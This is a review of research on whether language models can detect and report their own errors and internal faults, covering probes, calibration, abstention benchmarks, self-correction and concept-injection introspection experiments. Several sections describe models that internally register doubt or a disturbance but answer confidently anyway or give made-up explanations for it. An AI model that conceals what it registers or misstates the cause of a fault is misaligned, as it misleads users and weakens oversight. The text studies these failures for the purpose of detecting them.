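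A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build one, researchers run the model on many questions, record its activations at a chosen point in each answer, and mark each answer right or wrong. They then fit a formula, usually a weighted sum of the activations, that predicts which answers are right, and test it on new questions. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) describes one probe that predicts whether a program is correct and another that predicts whether the model's verdict on the program is correct. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) instead trains probes to predict semantic entropy from a single answer, which avoids the computation needed to generate many. Using a probe requires access to the activations, which users of commercial chatbots do not have.

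### Calibration from 2020 to 2026

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) tested three early language models, T5, BART and GPT-2. All three were poorly calibrated, meaning the probabilities they gave their answers were a poor guide to whether those answers were correct.

Kadavath and colleagues obtained much better results two years later with models of up to 52 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. On multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, the largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size. Replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made calibration worse. P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, was less robust. Without worked examples in the prompt, it was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed near 50%. Adding examples improved it, as did showing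 the model several of its own attempts on short questions. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models. This fits the argument that a checker tends to share the faults of what it checks, although smaller models may also make more obvious mistakes.

Newer models vary widely in calibration, or how closely their confidence matches their accuracy. A common measure is expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On a test of filling gaps in proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found average errors of 0.12 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1, and 0.13 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. These averages are respectable, but the largest gap in any one group was 0.50 for GPT-5.2, 0.75 for Gemini 3.1 and 0.22 for Claude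 Opus 4.5, so at some levels the first two models' confidence was nearly useless as a guide to accuracy. More accurate models were not always better calibrated. Claude Opus 4.5 got only 41% of the answers right, while Gemini 3, the second most accurate model, had an average error of 0.27.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) also found that newer models were not always better calibrated. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model of the same generation, scored 0.367, worse than the previous generation. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. The stated confidence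 of Anthropic's Fable 5 was much closer to its accuracy.

### What reasoning training does to confidence

Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding final answers that a program can check, such as the solution to an equation. The evidence on how this affects confidence appears contradictory. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the chance of being correct in five reasoning models from 2025, compared with 0.48 in the other models. But *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that training the small model Qwen3-8B this way made it more accurate but also more overconfident. One measure of its calibration error on competition mathematics rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

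The two studies measure different things. Confidence can correlate highly with accuracy and still always be too high. The first study also compares separate models, which differ in many ways besides reasoning training. The second follows one model through training, so it gives better evidence about cause, though only for that model. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that rewarding only correctness does not produce calibration and that developers have to train for it separately. This agrees with the earlier argument that scoring encourages guessing when it gives no credit for honest doubt.

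Working through a problem can give a model false confidence. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after solving each problem. The later figure was often better, but on logic problems Claude's calibration error rose from 0.341 to 0.472 after it had reasoned. The AUROC of its confidence, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, fell from 0.767 to 0.695.

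### Declining to answer

A model can also signal doubt by abstaining, such as by saying "I don't know", asking for missing information or pointing out a false assumption. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones. One question gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks for the dose without stating the dog's weight. Another language model classified each response as abstaining or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

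The share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained ranged from nearly all on one dataset to nearly none on another. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models with extra reasoning training abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. Some reasoning models invented the information missing from the questions. Letting one of the two reason for longer generally raised its accuracy but did not improve its abstention, and made it worse on one dataset. A prompt that described when to abstain helped models both with and without the extra reasoning training.

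These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but later work found a similar pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models were worse at abstaining than versions trained only to follow instructions. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) used 6,069 pairs of images and commands to test models that give instructions to robots. The models abstained in 41.3% of cases when the object in the command was absent, but in only 2.6% when the command could refer to several objects. GPT-5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning settings.

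Kirichenko and colleagues found that models expressed more uncertainty in their reasoning than in their final answers, which were often definite despite this doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to tell the user. In such cases, a trace of the problem exists, even in the text from which the model writes its answer, but the model fails to report it.

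A model can also abstain too readily. *FinCutBench* (2026) asked five models 1,800 multiple-choice questions about financial information from January to September 2026. It first required them to choose an answer, then allowed "I don't know". The results varied between models.

| Model | Right when forced to choose | Abstained when allowed | Right when it still answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
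| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 87.4% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0% | 63.7% | 52.2% |

When GPT-6 Astra did not abstain, its answers were almost all correct. But correct answers fell from 53.8% to 3.5% of all responses, so abstaining removed about 93% of its right answers along with nearly all the wrong ones. Some of those right answers were lucky guesses, since guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time, but guessing alone would not produce 53.8%. GPT-5.6 Terra kept more right answers but was still wrong in about 17% of all responses. A developer could reasonably prefer either policy, depending on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

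*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that the AbstentionBench benchmark sorts questions only into answerable and unanswerable ones. It has no category for questions that have an answer the model cannot work out, although recognising such questions would prevent many wrong answers.

### When a probe does better than the model's own verdict

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) give the clearest comparison between what a model contains and what it reports. They had small open models answer questions in their own words, marked the answers right or wrong, and left out refusals. They then tested several ways of predicting which answers were wrong. Earlier probes usually read the model's activations at the end of the question or the end of the reply. Orgad and colleagues also read them at the exact answer, such as the word "Hartford" in a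 long sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

The table gives AUROC values for two models on three datasets: TriviaQA (trivia questions), Winobias (questions about whom a pronoun refers to), and a set of mathematics problems. For token probabilities and P(True), the values are for the versions that focus on the exact answer.

| Model and dataset | Lowest token probability | P(True) | Probe at end of reply | Probe at exact answer |
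|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, pronouns | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, pronouns | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Agolli cites the first row, where the probe reached 0.85 and the model's own verdict 0.74. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and each method raises false alarms on 5% of right answers, the probe would catch about 43% of the wrong answers and the verdict about 23%. The gap is wider on the other two tasks. On pronouns, Mistral's verdict was worse than guessing because it tended to rate wrong answers above right ones.

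The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the probe was trained on labelled answers to the same kind of question, while the model received only a prompt. Training might teach the model to report more of what the probe finds. On the other hand, P(True) is a precise probability that users never see, and a plain "yes, that's correct" would convey less than that number does. Ordinary token probabilities sometimes hold much of the information too. In the table, Llama 3's token probabilities came within 0.04 of the probe on trivia and 0.06 on mathematics.

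In a further experiment, Orgad and colleagues had Mistral answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose among the answers. This improved accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions, including some that the model usually got wrong. The activations therefore carried information that could distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, even though the model kept producing the wrong one. But in other cases, information about errors can affect behaviour. Agolli cites a 2026 experiment by Kumaran and colleagues with causal evidence that internal representations of confidence drive models' decisions to abstain.

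### Whether probes work on new kinds of question

A developer cannot label errors for every question users might ask, so a probe is more useful if it works on questions unlike those it was trained on. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance, but they rarely did better than the model's token probabilities, which require no training. Some probes transferred between tasks that need similar skills, such as different kinds of factual recall. The researchers conclude that models have several separate signals of truth, each tied to a skill, rather than a universal one.

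Kadavath and colleagues had found a similar weakness when they trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. When the 52-billion-parameter model was trained on trivia alone, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia and 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.624 on school mathematics problems and 0.606 on a passage-completion task. Training on four kinds of question, still excluding the mathematics problems, raised the figure for those problems to 0.752, which was still below the 0.864 for trivia.

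Semantic entropy needs no labelled errors, so it avoids this problem. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues found that it had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a probe, which did even worse on datasets unlike its training data. Their probe read the model's final activations, and Orgad and colleagues' results suggest that errors are harder to detect there. On trivia, Orgad and colleagues' Mistral probe scored only 0.71 at the end of the reply. The low score in Farquhar and colleagues' study is therefore weak evidence against probes in general, but probes did worse on new data in all three studies.

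A successful probe may also be detecting something other than correctness. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.683, but token probabilities and simple features of the question reached 0.681, so the probe may mostly have learned which questions were hard. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe rated the right one higher in 74% of pairs. In one set of answers, however, the right one also tended to come later in the text, so the probe may partly have been detecting the timing.

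### Self-correction without outside help

If models contain information about their mistakes, asking them to check their work might bring it out, but early results were discouraging. In the 2024 paper *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to look for problems in their answers and then answer again, without tools or hints. The reviews spoiled more answers than they repaired. They also noted that some earlier successes had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. This keeps the model from changing right answers, but a user who had the correct answers would not need the model.

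In a 2025 study that Agolli cites, Kumaran and colleagues found that a model became more confident in an answer when it saw that answer again, but also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it. When a model reviews its work, rereading could therefore make it more confident in a wrong answer, while a request to look for problems might make it abandon a correct one.

Training can make models better at correcting their own answers. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Aviral Kumar and colleagues trained Google's Gemini models on their own attempts at correction and obtained net gains in mathematics and programming without outside feedback. Reasoning models also revise their work as they go. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into the reasoning of such models and found that the models could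 still reach the right answer, sometimes without acknowledging the error. A probe on the final answer's activations could distinguish these cases from ones with sound reasoning.

The researchers interpret this difference as a hidden ability to criticise and repair reasoning. But the two sets of cases also contained different text, so the probe might simply have detected the inserted error. They also chose cases in which the model had recovered, so the results cannot show how often it fails to recover. A silent repair is harmless if it works, but if it fails, the user gets a wrong answer and no sign that the reasoning contained an error.

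### Image and medical classifiers

Image classifiers raise the same problem in a simpler form, because they choose from a fixed list of labels and give a probability for each. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Chuan Guo and colleagues found that the networks of the time were less well calibrated than those of a decade earlier. Rescaling the probabilities with a single number largely corrected the miscalibration for images like those in the training data.

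The correction is less reliable when conditions change. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested classifiers on increasingly distorted images. As the distortion grew, every method they tried became less accurate and gave worse confidence estimates, and good calibration on ordinary images did not guarantee good calibration on distorted ones. Combining several separately trained networks worked best. A hospital that replaces its scanner may therefore need to recheck a classifier's confidence estimates as well as its accuracy.

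Some inputs also fit none of a classifier's labels. A classifier trained on a fixed list of skin diseases, for example, must choose from that list even when the patient has something else, unless it can reject the image. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2022), by Abhijit Guha Roy and colleagues, describes a system trained on photographs of rare conditions to recognise cases outside its main list. These photographs give the detector examples of abnormal inputs, which the impossibility theorems for such detectors assume it lacks. It may still miss conditions that resemble neither the common diseases nor the rare ones in its training data.

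### Confident errors

All these methods work best when the model's computations show signs of doubt. A model that has learned a common misconception may give the false answer every time, with high token probabilities, and then judge it to be true. In a University of Oxford (2024) announcement of the semantic entropy work, Sebastian Farquhar said that the method would not catch consistent mistakes, and that the most dangerous failures occur when a system is "confident and systematic".

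Probes can in principle detect consistent mistakes, because they learn from labelled errors rather than relying on disagreement between answers. But Orgad and colleagues found such mistakes hard to recognise. They sorted trivia questions by how four models answered them over 30 attempts, then trained probes to tell each category from the rest. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for those that usually drew the same wrong answer. These figures measure how well a probe identifies the category, not what share of consistent mistakes an ordinary error detector would miss, but they suggest that a model's internal activations look much the same for a consistent mistake as for other answers.

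In one condition of the audit of GPT-5.6 Sol, where the evidence was buried, the model gave 123 answers with a stated confidence, and 26 of them were wrong. A user who treated any confidence below 90% as a warning would have received five warnings, four of them justified. The other 22 wrong answers were among the 118 with a stated confidence of at least 90%. The model's confidence in those 118 averaged about 98%, but only 81% of them were right. Catching the 22 errors would have required information from outside the model's own assessment, such as a second look at the evidence.

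A wrong answer is only one kind of malfunction. If a bank's lookup tool returns yesterday's balance without a date, a model can copy the figure correctly and be justifiably confident that it did. Ten attempts would all produce the same balance, so semantic entropy would be zero, and a probe trained on trivia would have nothing to detect. These experiments also do not measure whether a model would notice that its service had slowed down, that an update had changed its behaviour, or that it had converted only three of five files.

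## Experiments that alter a model and ask whether it notices

Researchers can test a language model's reports about itself by deliberately introducing faults. They change the model's activations while it is running, ask it whether anything has changed, and compare its answer with the one it gives when they have changed nothing.

Experimenters cause the change themselves so that they can check the model's reports against it. Models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts and feelings, so they can write plausible descriptions of themselves whatever is going on inside them. Without a known change to compare it with, nobody can check a chatbot's statement that it feels "a little off". If an experimenter alters the chatbot's activations in half of its conversations, and it makes that statement mostly in those, the statement is evidence of the alteration.

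*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for counting a model's report about its internal state as introspection. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not have inferred the answer from its own earlier output. It must also register that it is in the state, rather than just produce a word that the state makes likely. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence on this last condition. Someone who only wants a warning can drop the third condition when the output shows the fault, because a model that finds the fault by rereading its output is then just as useful.

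### How concept injection works

A model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which adds to a long list of numbers for every token. Many concepts correspond to recognisable patterns in these numbers, so researchers can insert a concept by adding its pattern. Lindsey's procedure, known as concept injection, had five steps:

1. He gave the model the prompt "Tell me about dust" and recorded its activations at one layer just before it replied.
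2. He did the same for many other words and subtracted their average, which left a pattern specific to dust, called a concept vector.
3. In a new conversation, he told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
4. While the model processed the question and wrote its answer, he added the vector to its activations at the same layer.
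5. He also ran the conversation without adding anything, which made a sham run.

The injection changes the activations h to h + αv, where v is the concept vector and α is the injection's strength. The model receives the same text with or without the injection, so it cannot tell from the text whether an injection occurred.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the responses. A response succeeded only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, identified the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. An injected concept tends to appear in whatever the model writes, so without the last requirement, a model could pass by inferring the concept from its own text. In one run, the model denied detecting anything, then used the word "amphitheaters" where it made no sense, and only then said it had detected a thought about amphitheaters.

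### Results on Claude models

Lindsey tested nine commercial Claude models, all from 2025 or earlier. The two most successful, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, met all the criteria in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. They may have noticed injections in more than 20% of trials, because a response that named the wrong concept counted as a failure. None of the nine models claimed to detect a thought in 100 runs without an injection.

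An alarm with these rates would be strong evidence of a malfunction when it sounded, but its silence would be only weak evidence that the system was working, as with the earlier detector that had a 20% hit rate. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because a true rate of up to about 3% is compatible with no false alarms in 100 sham runs. At a 3% rate, if 200 of 10,000 tasks failed, the alarm would produce 294 false alarms and 40 true ones.

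Success depended heavily on where Lindsey injected the concept and how strongly. In Opus 4.1, the success rate peaked at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. At lower strengths, the model usually denied that anything had happened. At higher strengths, it wrote about the concept instead of reporting the injection. After an injection of "vegetables", for example, it wrote about fruits and vegetables being good for it. Still stronger injections often produced garbled text. A strong disturbance can therefore prevent the model from reporting it, because the disturbed system is also the one doing the checking.

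The wording of the question also mattered. When Lindsey left out the explanation of injected thoughts and asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, which is much closer to what an ordinary user might ask, the model gave more false alarms and fewer informative answers. It said yes in 20% of sham runs and 42% of runs with an injection, for a d′ of about 0.64, lower than the 0.8 of the weak detector described earlier. Only 2 of the 50 responses with an injection gave any sign that the model had noticed the concept.

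Another experiment tested whether Claude could tell that it had not chosen a word in its own output. Lindsey inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's previous reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. Models typically said it was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations before the inserted reply, Opus 4.1 was more likely to claim the word as its own and invent a reason for it. The web version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* adds that injecting the concept after the inserted word did not have a similar effect. The model therefore seems to compare what it wrote with what it had been preparing to write. It could use such a comparison to detect a fault that corrupts only the output, but not one that also corrupts the preparation.

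### Whether injection just pushes models towards "yes"

The most direct objection to these results is that an injection may make a model more likely to say yes to anything. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), Ely Hahami and colleagues found that injections made the models they tested more likely to answer yes, so a yes alone is misleading. Lindsey had checked for this by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers.

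In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with tougher checks on two of the largest open models, using 821 concepts. They added questions that resembled the original one but whose correct answer was plainly no. At one setting, the Qwen model said in 29% of its coherent responses that it detected a feeling of having hands, and it answered yes in 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. At some settings, however, it answered yes to the real question clearly more often than to any of the absurd ones. A bias toward answering yes therefore explains a good part of the effect in this model, and perhaps all of it at some layers, but not the whole effect.

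| | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in sham runs | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Claimed to detect an injection, worst and best layer | 3.6%, 53.9% | 4.3%, 31.7% |
| Named the right concept, worst and best layer | 1.3%, 13.9% | 0.7%, 12.9% |

The percentages in the table exclude incoherent responses, so the share of all injections that led to a usable report was lower. Lederman and Mahowald accepted settings at which as few as 5% of responses were coherent. For Llama, they searched strengths from 3 to 11 but analysed only those from 7 to 10. Anyone who tested the same model with weaker injections, or at layer 70, where claims of detection were rarest, could easily find almost none. A failed replication on Llama 3.1 405B is therefore compatible with their positive result, and shows how narrow the range of favourable conditions is.

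Asking the model to locate the change avoids the bias, because a tendency to say yes does not help it choose between locations. Hahami and colleagues asked models which of several numbered sentences researchers had altered, and a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters chose correctly 88% of the time. A preference for certain numbers could still affect the answers, but it could hardly produce a score that high if the altered sentence varied.

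### An alarm without a diagnosis

When the models in Lederman and Mahowald's experiment detected an injection but named the wrong concept, their guesses had little to do with what the researchers injected. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. The wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant and common words, which suggests that the models detected something unusual and then guessed a default word.

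Two further experiments separate detecting a change from identifying it. In one, Lederman and Mahowald placed the injected word in the conversation beforehand, as though the model had already said it. At every layer, this raised the share of correct names more than it raised the share of detections. In the other, they stopped the injection before the model began to answer, and correct names were much rarer. They conclude that the models detect a disturbance through one process and identify its content mostly because the continuing injection pushes them to talk about it.

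A report like this would warn a user that something was wrong, but its explanation would usually be made up. The warning alone would still be useful, though a model that reported a disturbance and confidently gave the wrong cause could lead an engineer to check the wrong component.

Shashwat Singh and colleagues argue in *Can LLMs Introspect? A Reality Check* (2026) that models cannot reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a change to their input, so apparent introspection may be a general sensitivity to anything odd. This distinction is important for studying self-knowledge. It matters less for raising an alarm, since a corrupted input is also worth reporting, but whoever repairs the system needs to know whether the fault is in the model or its input.

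### How a change becomes a report, or fails to

Models may detect injections that they don't report. Lederman and Mahowald studied runs in which a model had denied detecting an injection, and estimated how strongly it leaned towards "yes" or "no" at each layer. In the middle layers, the ratio of yes to no was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in sham runs, but it fell again in the last layers. Injection lowered the ratio on ordinary questions whose answer was no, so a general bias towards yes does not explain the pattern. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues describe a similar hidden signal in *Latent Introspection* (2026).

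In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Uzay Macar and colleagues propose an explanation for how a model can sometimes report an injection. The model answers "no" by default, and one group of internal features maintains that default. An injection activates other, earlier features, which suppress the first group and so allow a "yes". They also found that this kind of detection emerges during preference optimisation, a late stage of training in which a model learns to favour responses that people prefer. Lindsey's results fit this, as the models he tested that had not yet had such training produced many false alarms and had no net success.

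Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, object that Macar's account relies on a separately trained approximation of the model and on another model's grading of free-form replies. Their test uses neither. A prompt contains ten labelled tokens, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model must answer with the label of the altered token or with "none", and only its first output token counts, so it cannot use its earlier output as a clue. The table averages the results over six ways of labelling the tokens.

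| Model | Located the injection (chance is 10%) | False alarms in sham runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 12% |

These small models did far better than chance, though the test favoured them by using only concepts that had given the best results in a preliminary round. The false alarms are a serious weakness. If faults affected 2% of tasks, only about 14% of Gemma's alarms would be true, even if it detected every fault. The labels also had a large effect. Llama correctly answered "none" in 97% of sham runs when the labels were letters in alphabetical order, but in only 13% when they were digits in shuffled order.

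Zou and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that produce the answer, concentrating on attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. They identified two groups by copying the output of selected heads from an injected run into a sham run, and vice versa. In each model, 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers, about 3% to 4% of all heads, influence whether the model reports a change at all. One or two "router heads" in a later layer influence which position it names.

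To see how the groups interact, the researchers combined gate outputs from an injection at one token with router outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router's token in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate's token in 3% to 5%. When the gate heads behaved as in a sham run, the models mostly answered "none", even though the router heads held information about the injection's position. In terms of the four steps from fault to warning, a trace of the change had passed through most of the model, usually without producing a report.

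Some concepts were easier to locate than others. The gate heads' response depended less on the size of the disturbance than on whether it lay in a direction those heads are sensitive to, so a model could miss a large fault and report a small one.

### Eight open models and no detection

Ferrara (August 2026) reached a much more negative result in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (OWMI), a test that uses ordinary benchmark questions. Software runs the model on each question twice, first without interference and then with one internal component altered, for example by setting its activations to zero, scaling them, adding noise or replacing them. It then asks the model whether its computation changed, how sure it is, where the change was and what kind of thing changed.

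OWMI compares the answers with three controls. Sham runs expose a model that always reports a change. Random alterations, which ideally disturb the output as much as the targeted one, show whether the model has detected the particular change or just general damage. An unaltered copy of the model, which is given only the visible text, shows how much anyone could infer without access to the model's internal state.

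Ferrara tested eight open models from seven families, with 0.5 billion to 15 billion parameters, and collected over 78,000 measurements. The most precise result is from 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs on two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The models' reports had an AUROC of about 0.5007, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Ferrara calculates that any real advantage over guessing is below 0.15 percentage points. The comparison of all eight models used only 508 pairs and also showed no overall difference. A third set of tests altered attention heads and other components at six depths in three models, and again showed no usable detection.

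The two most closely studied models failed in opposite ways. In the eight-model comparison, Qwen reported no change in every readable answer, whether or not it had been altered. Mistral reported a change in 95% of altered runs but also in 89% of sham runs, so its detection rate alone would have greatly overstated its ability to detect changes.

The exact bound depends on how unreadable answers are counted. Many answers did not follow the required format, and Ferrara's main analysis drops any pair that contains one. When he instead counted them as no evidence of a change, the d′ for the 11,216 pairs moved from 0.004 to −0.122. Neither method gives any sign that the models detected the alterations.

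The alterations did leave traces in the models' activations. Ferrara trained a probe on 144 sets of activations from altered and sham runs and tested it on 48 others. It classified 95.8% correctly for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral, where guessing would give 50%. With activations from deeper layers, up to the last ones before the model answers, it made no mistakes on the 48 for either model. Information about the alteration was therefore present at a stage where the model could have used it in a report.

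He also trained a version of Qwen to report alterations, partly to check that his test could detect a true report. The training used 400 random patterns that replaced activations at the start of the text, along with 400 sham cases. The model then answered correctly on all 100 new patterns and all 100 new sham runs, which shows that a model of this size can learn to report a change in its own activations. Because the test used the same kind of replacement as the training, at the same layer and positions, it does not show that the model would report other changes.

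Another result suggests that yes-or-no answers leave out some of what a model could report. The untrained Qwen always answered that nothing had changed, but its average stated confidence was 62% when something had changed and 86% when nothing had. That confidence separated altered from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.647. Ferrara notes that he chose this estimate because it was the largest of eight and did not correct for that selection, though he regards the effect in Qwen as established.

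### Squaring the null result with the positive ones

Model size cannot be the whole explanation for the differing results. Claude Opus 4.1 is far more capable than any of the eight models Ferrara tested, but Zou and colleagues found above-chance detection in models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, which Ferrara also tested.

The kind of alteration probably matters more. Lindsey and Zou added patterns that carry meaning for the model, at layers and strengths chosen because they worked. Ferrara mostly scaled, removed or suppressed what was already there, and averaged over conditions instead of choosing the best. Other experiments suggest that meaning helps. Opus 4.1 detected random patterns only when they were much stronger, and even then only 9 in 100. In Zou's test, accuracy was below chance for random patterns of the same size as the concept vectors.

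Ferrara's null result may be specific to the targeted alterations. In seven of the eight models, reports of a change were more common after a random disturbance than after the targeted one (58% versus 30% for Phi-4, and 38% versus 7% for GLM-4). Since the targeted alterations gave rates close to those of sham runs, the higher rates after random disturbances suggest that some models did react to certain disturbances. However, the numbers are small, and the random disturbance truly matched the targeted one in its effect on the output only for Qwen.

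Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B, an open model, and asked it which one they had altered. With the same strength of injection, the model chose correctly 89.6% of the time when they made the change at the first layer, but only 37.7% when they made it six layers later (chance is 11.1%). A null result at one site, such as the layer where Ferrara ran most of his tests, is therefore weak evidence about other sites.

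The same study gives reason not to read too much into successful probes. OLMo's developers publish versions of the model from throughout its training, so Rubin and colleagues could follow the probe and the model's answers over time. After 8.4 billion tokens, very early in training, the probe located the altered sentence with 98.3% accuracy while the model's own answers were at chance. Even before any training, when the network's parameters were still random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. A strong disturbance spreads through a network of this design and leaves a trace that a probe can find. Finding that trace shows that something outside the model could raise an alarm, but not that the model has knowledge it is failing to share.

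On balance, the positive and negative results are compatible, because some models can report some large, meaningful changes under conditions researchers tuned, but they miss most others. Applying both kinds of alteration to the same models, with the same questions, would show how much of the difference in results comes from the alteration and how much from the model.

### Changing the words instead of the activations

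In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) instead gives the model no hint that anything might happen. While the model answers a simple factual question, software replaces each "the" it writes with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model has to continue from the altered text. Three other models then judge whether the answer remarks on the odd word, whether it still gives the correct information, whether it becomes incoherent, and whether it states that a word was replaced.

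Cetoli tested how 19 open models respond when a word is replaced with an odd one, running 10,100 trials on each. Depending on the model, 62% to 97% of answers became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word, while 12% to 48% still contained the right information. Between 1% and 46% of answers remarked on the odd word. Fewer than 0.1% of all answers stated that a word had been replaced, and the highest rate for any model was 1.3%.

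When models did comment, they usually gave a false explanation. Qwen2.5 14B, which had been stating the number of letters in the alphabet, treated the word "doormat" as a typing error in the user's question. Gemma 3 27B replied that it had been trying to be playful. Like the guesses of "apple", these explanations show that a model can notice an anomaly and still mislead the user about its cause.

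Cetoli also measured surprisal, which is −ln p for a token to which the model had given probability p. In all 19 models, surprisal over the eight tokens after each replacement was higher than in a normal answer, by between 0.06 and 0.54. The largest rise, which corresponds to a fall of about 42% in the typical probability of a token, occurred in gpt-oss-20B, which remarked on the odd word in only 13% of its answers. The model that remarked most often had a rise of 0.18. Cetoli takes the higher surprisal as a sign that models register the change internally without expressing it. It is weak evidence for that, because a nonsense word makes the following text harder to predict whether or not the model has any representation of the tampering.

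The design also makes an accurate report unusually hard to write, because the same replacement applies to any "the" in the model's explanation. One model that tried to correct its list of weekdays ended up suggesting that "hammock should be replaced with Sunday". This makes the experiment an unfair test of introspection, but it is still a realistic test of malfunction reporting, since a fault that corrupts a system's answers will often corrupt its warnings too. Asking models directly does not seem to solve the problem. Cetoli cites two studies, from 2025 and 2026, in which researchers edited the written reasoning of reasoning models and then asked the models whether anyone had changed it. Both studies found only modest detection rates.

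### How far an injected concept resembles a natural fault

Several features of an injected concept make it easier to detect. It is sudden, it has a meaning, and it affects one layer while the rest of the model keeps working normally. The model has also usually just read that this might happen. In the web version of his study, Lindsey concedes that models never encounter injection in training, and that their responses to it may not reflect how they would behave in more natural situations.

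A bad weight update, such as the installation of a damaged or badly trained version of a model, is permanent and can affect every layer, including those that produce the model's report. The model also has no healthy state to compare itself with. In the closest experiment, *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices and found that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking, so a change in the weights can show up in a self-description. But risk-seeking is a coherent habit with a familiar name, and the researchers asked about it directly. Slightly worse arithmetic would not be such a habit, and a developer unaware of the damage would not know to ask about it.

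Numerical corruption, in which hardware or software produces wrong values during a computation, is more like random noise than a concept. Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues tested something close to it in *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations* (2026). Dropout sets a random share of the activations to zero, and Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each. The researchers found that OLMo models become able during their basic training to say where the disturbance was. Rubin and colleagues used random patterns in half of their trials and found that a model could often locate them. At the less favourable layer, it was right in 32.6% of trials with random patterns and 42.8% of trials with concepts.

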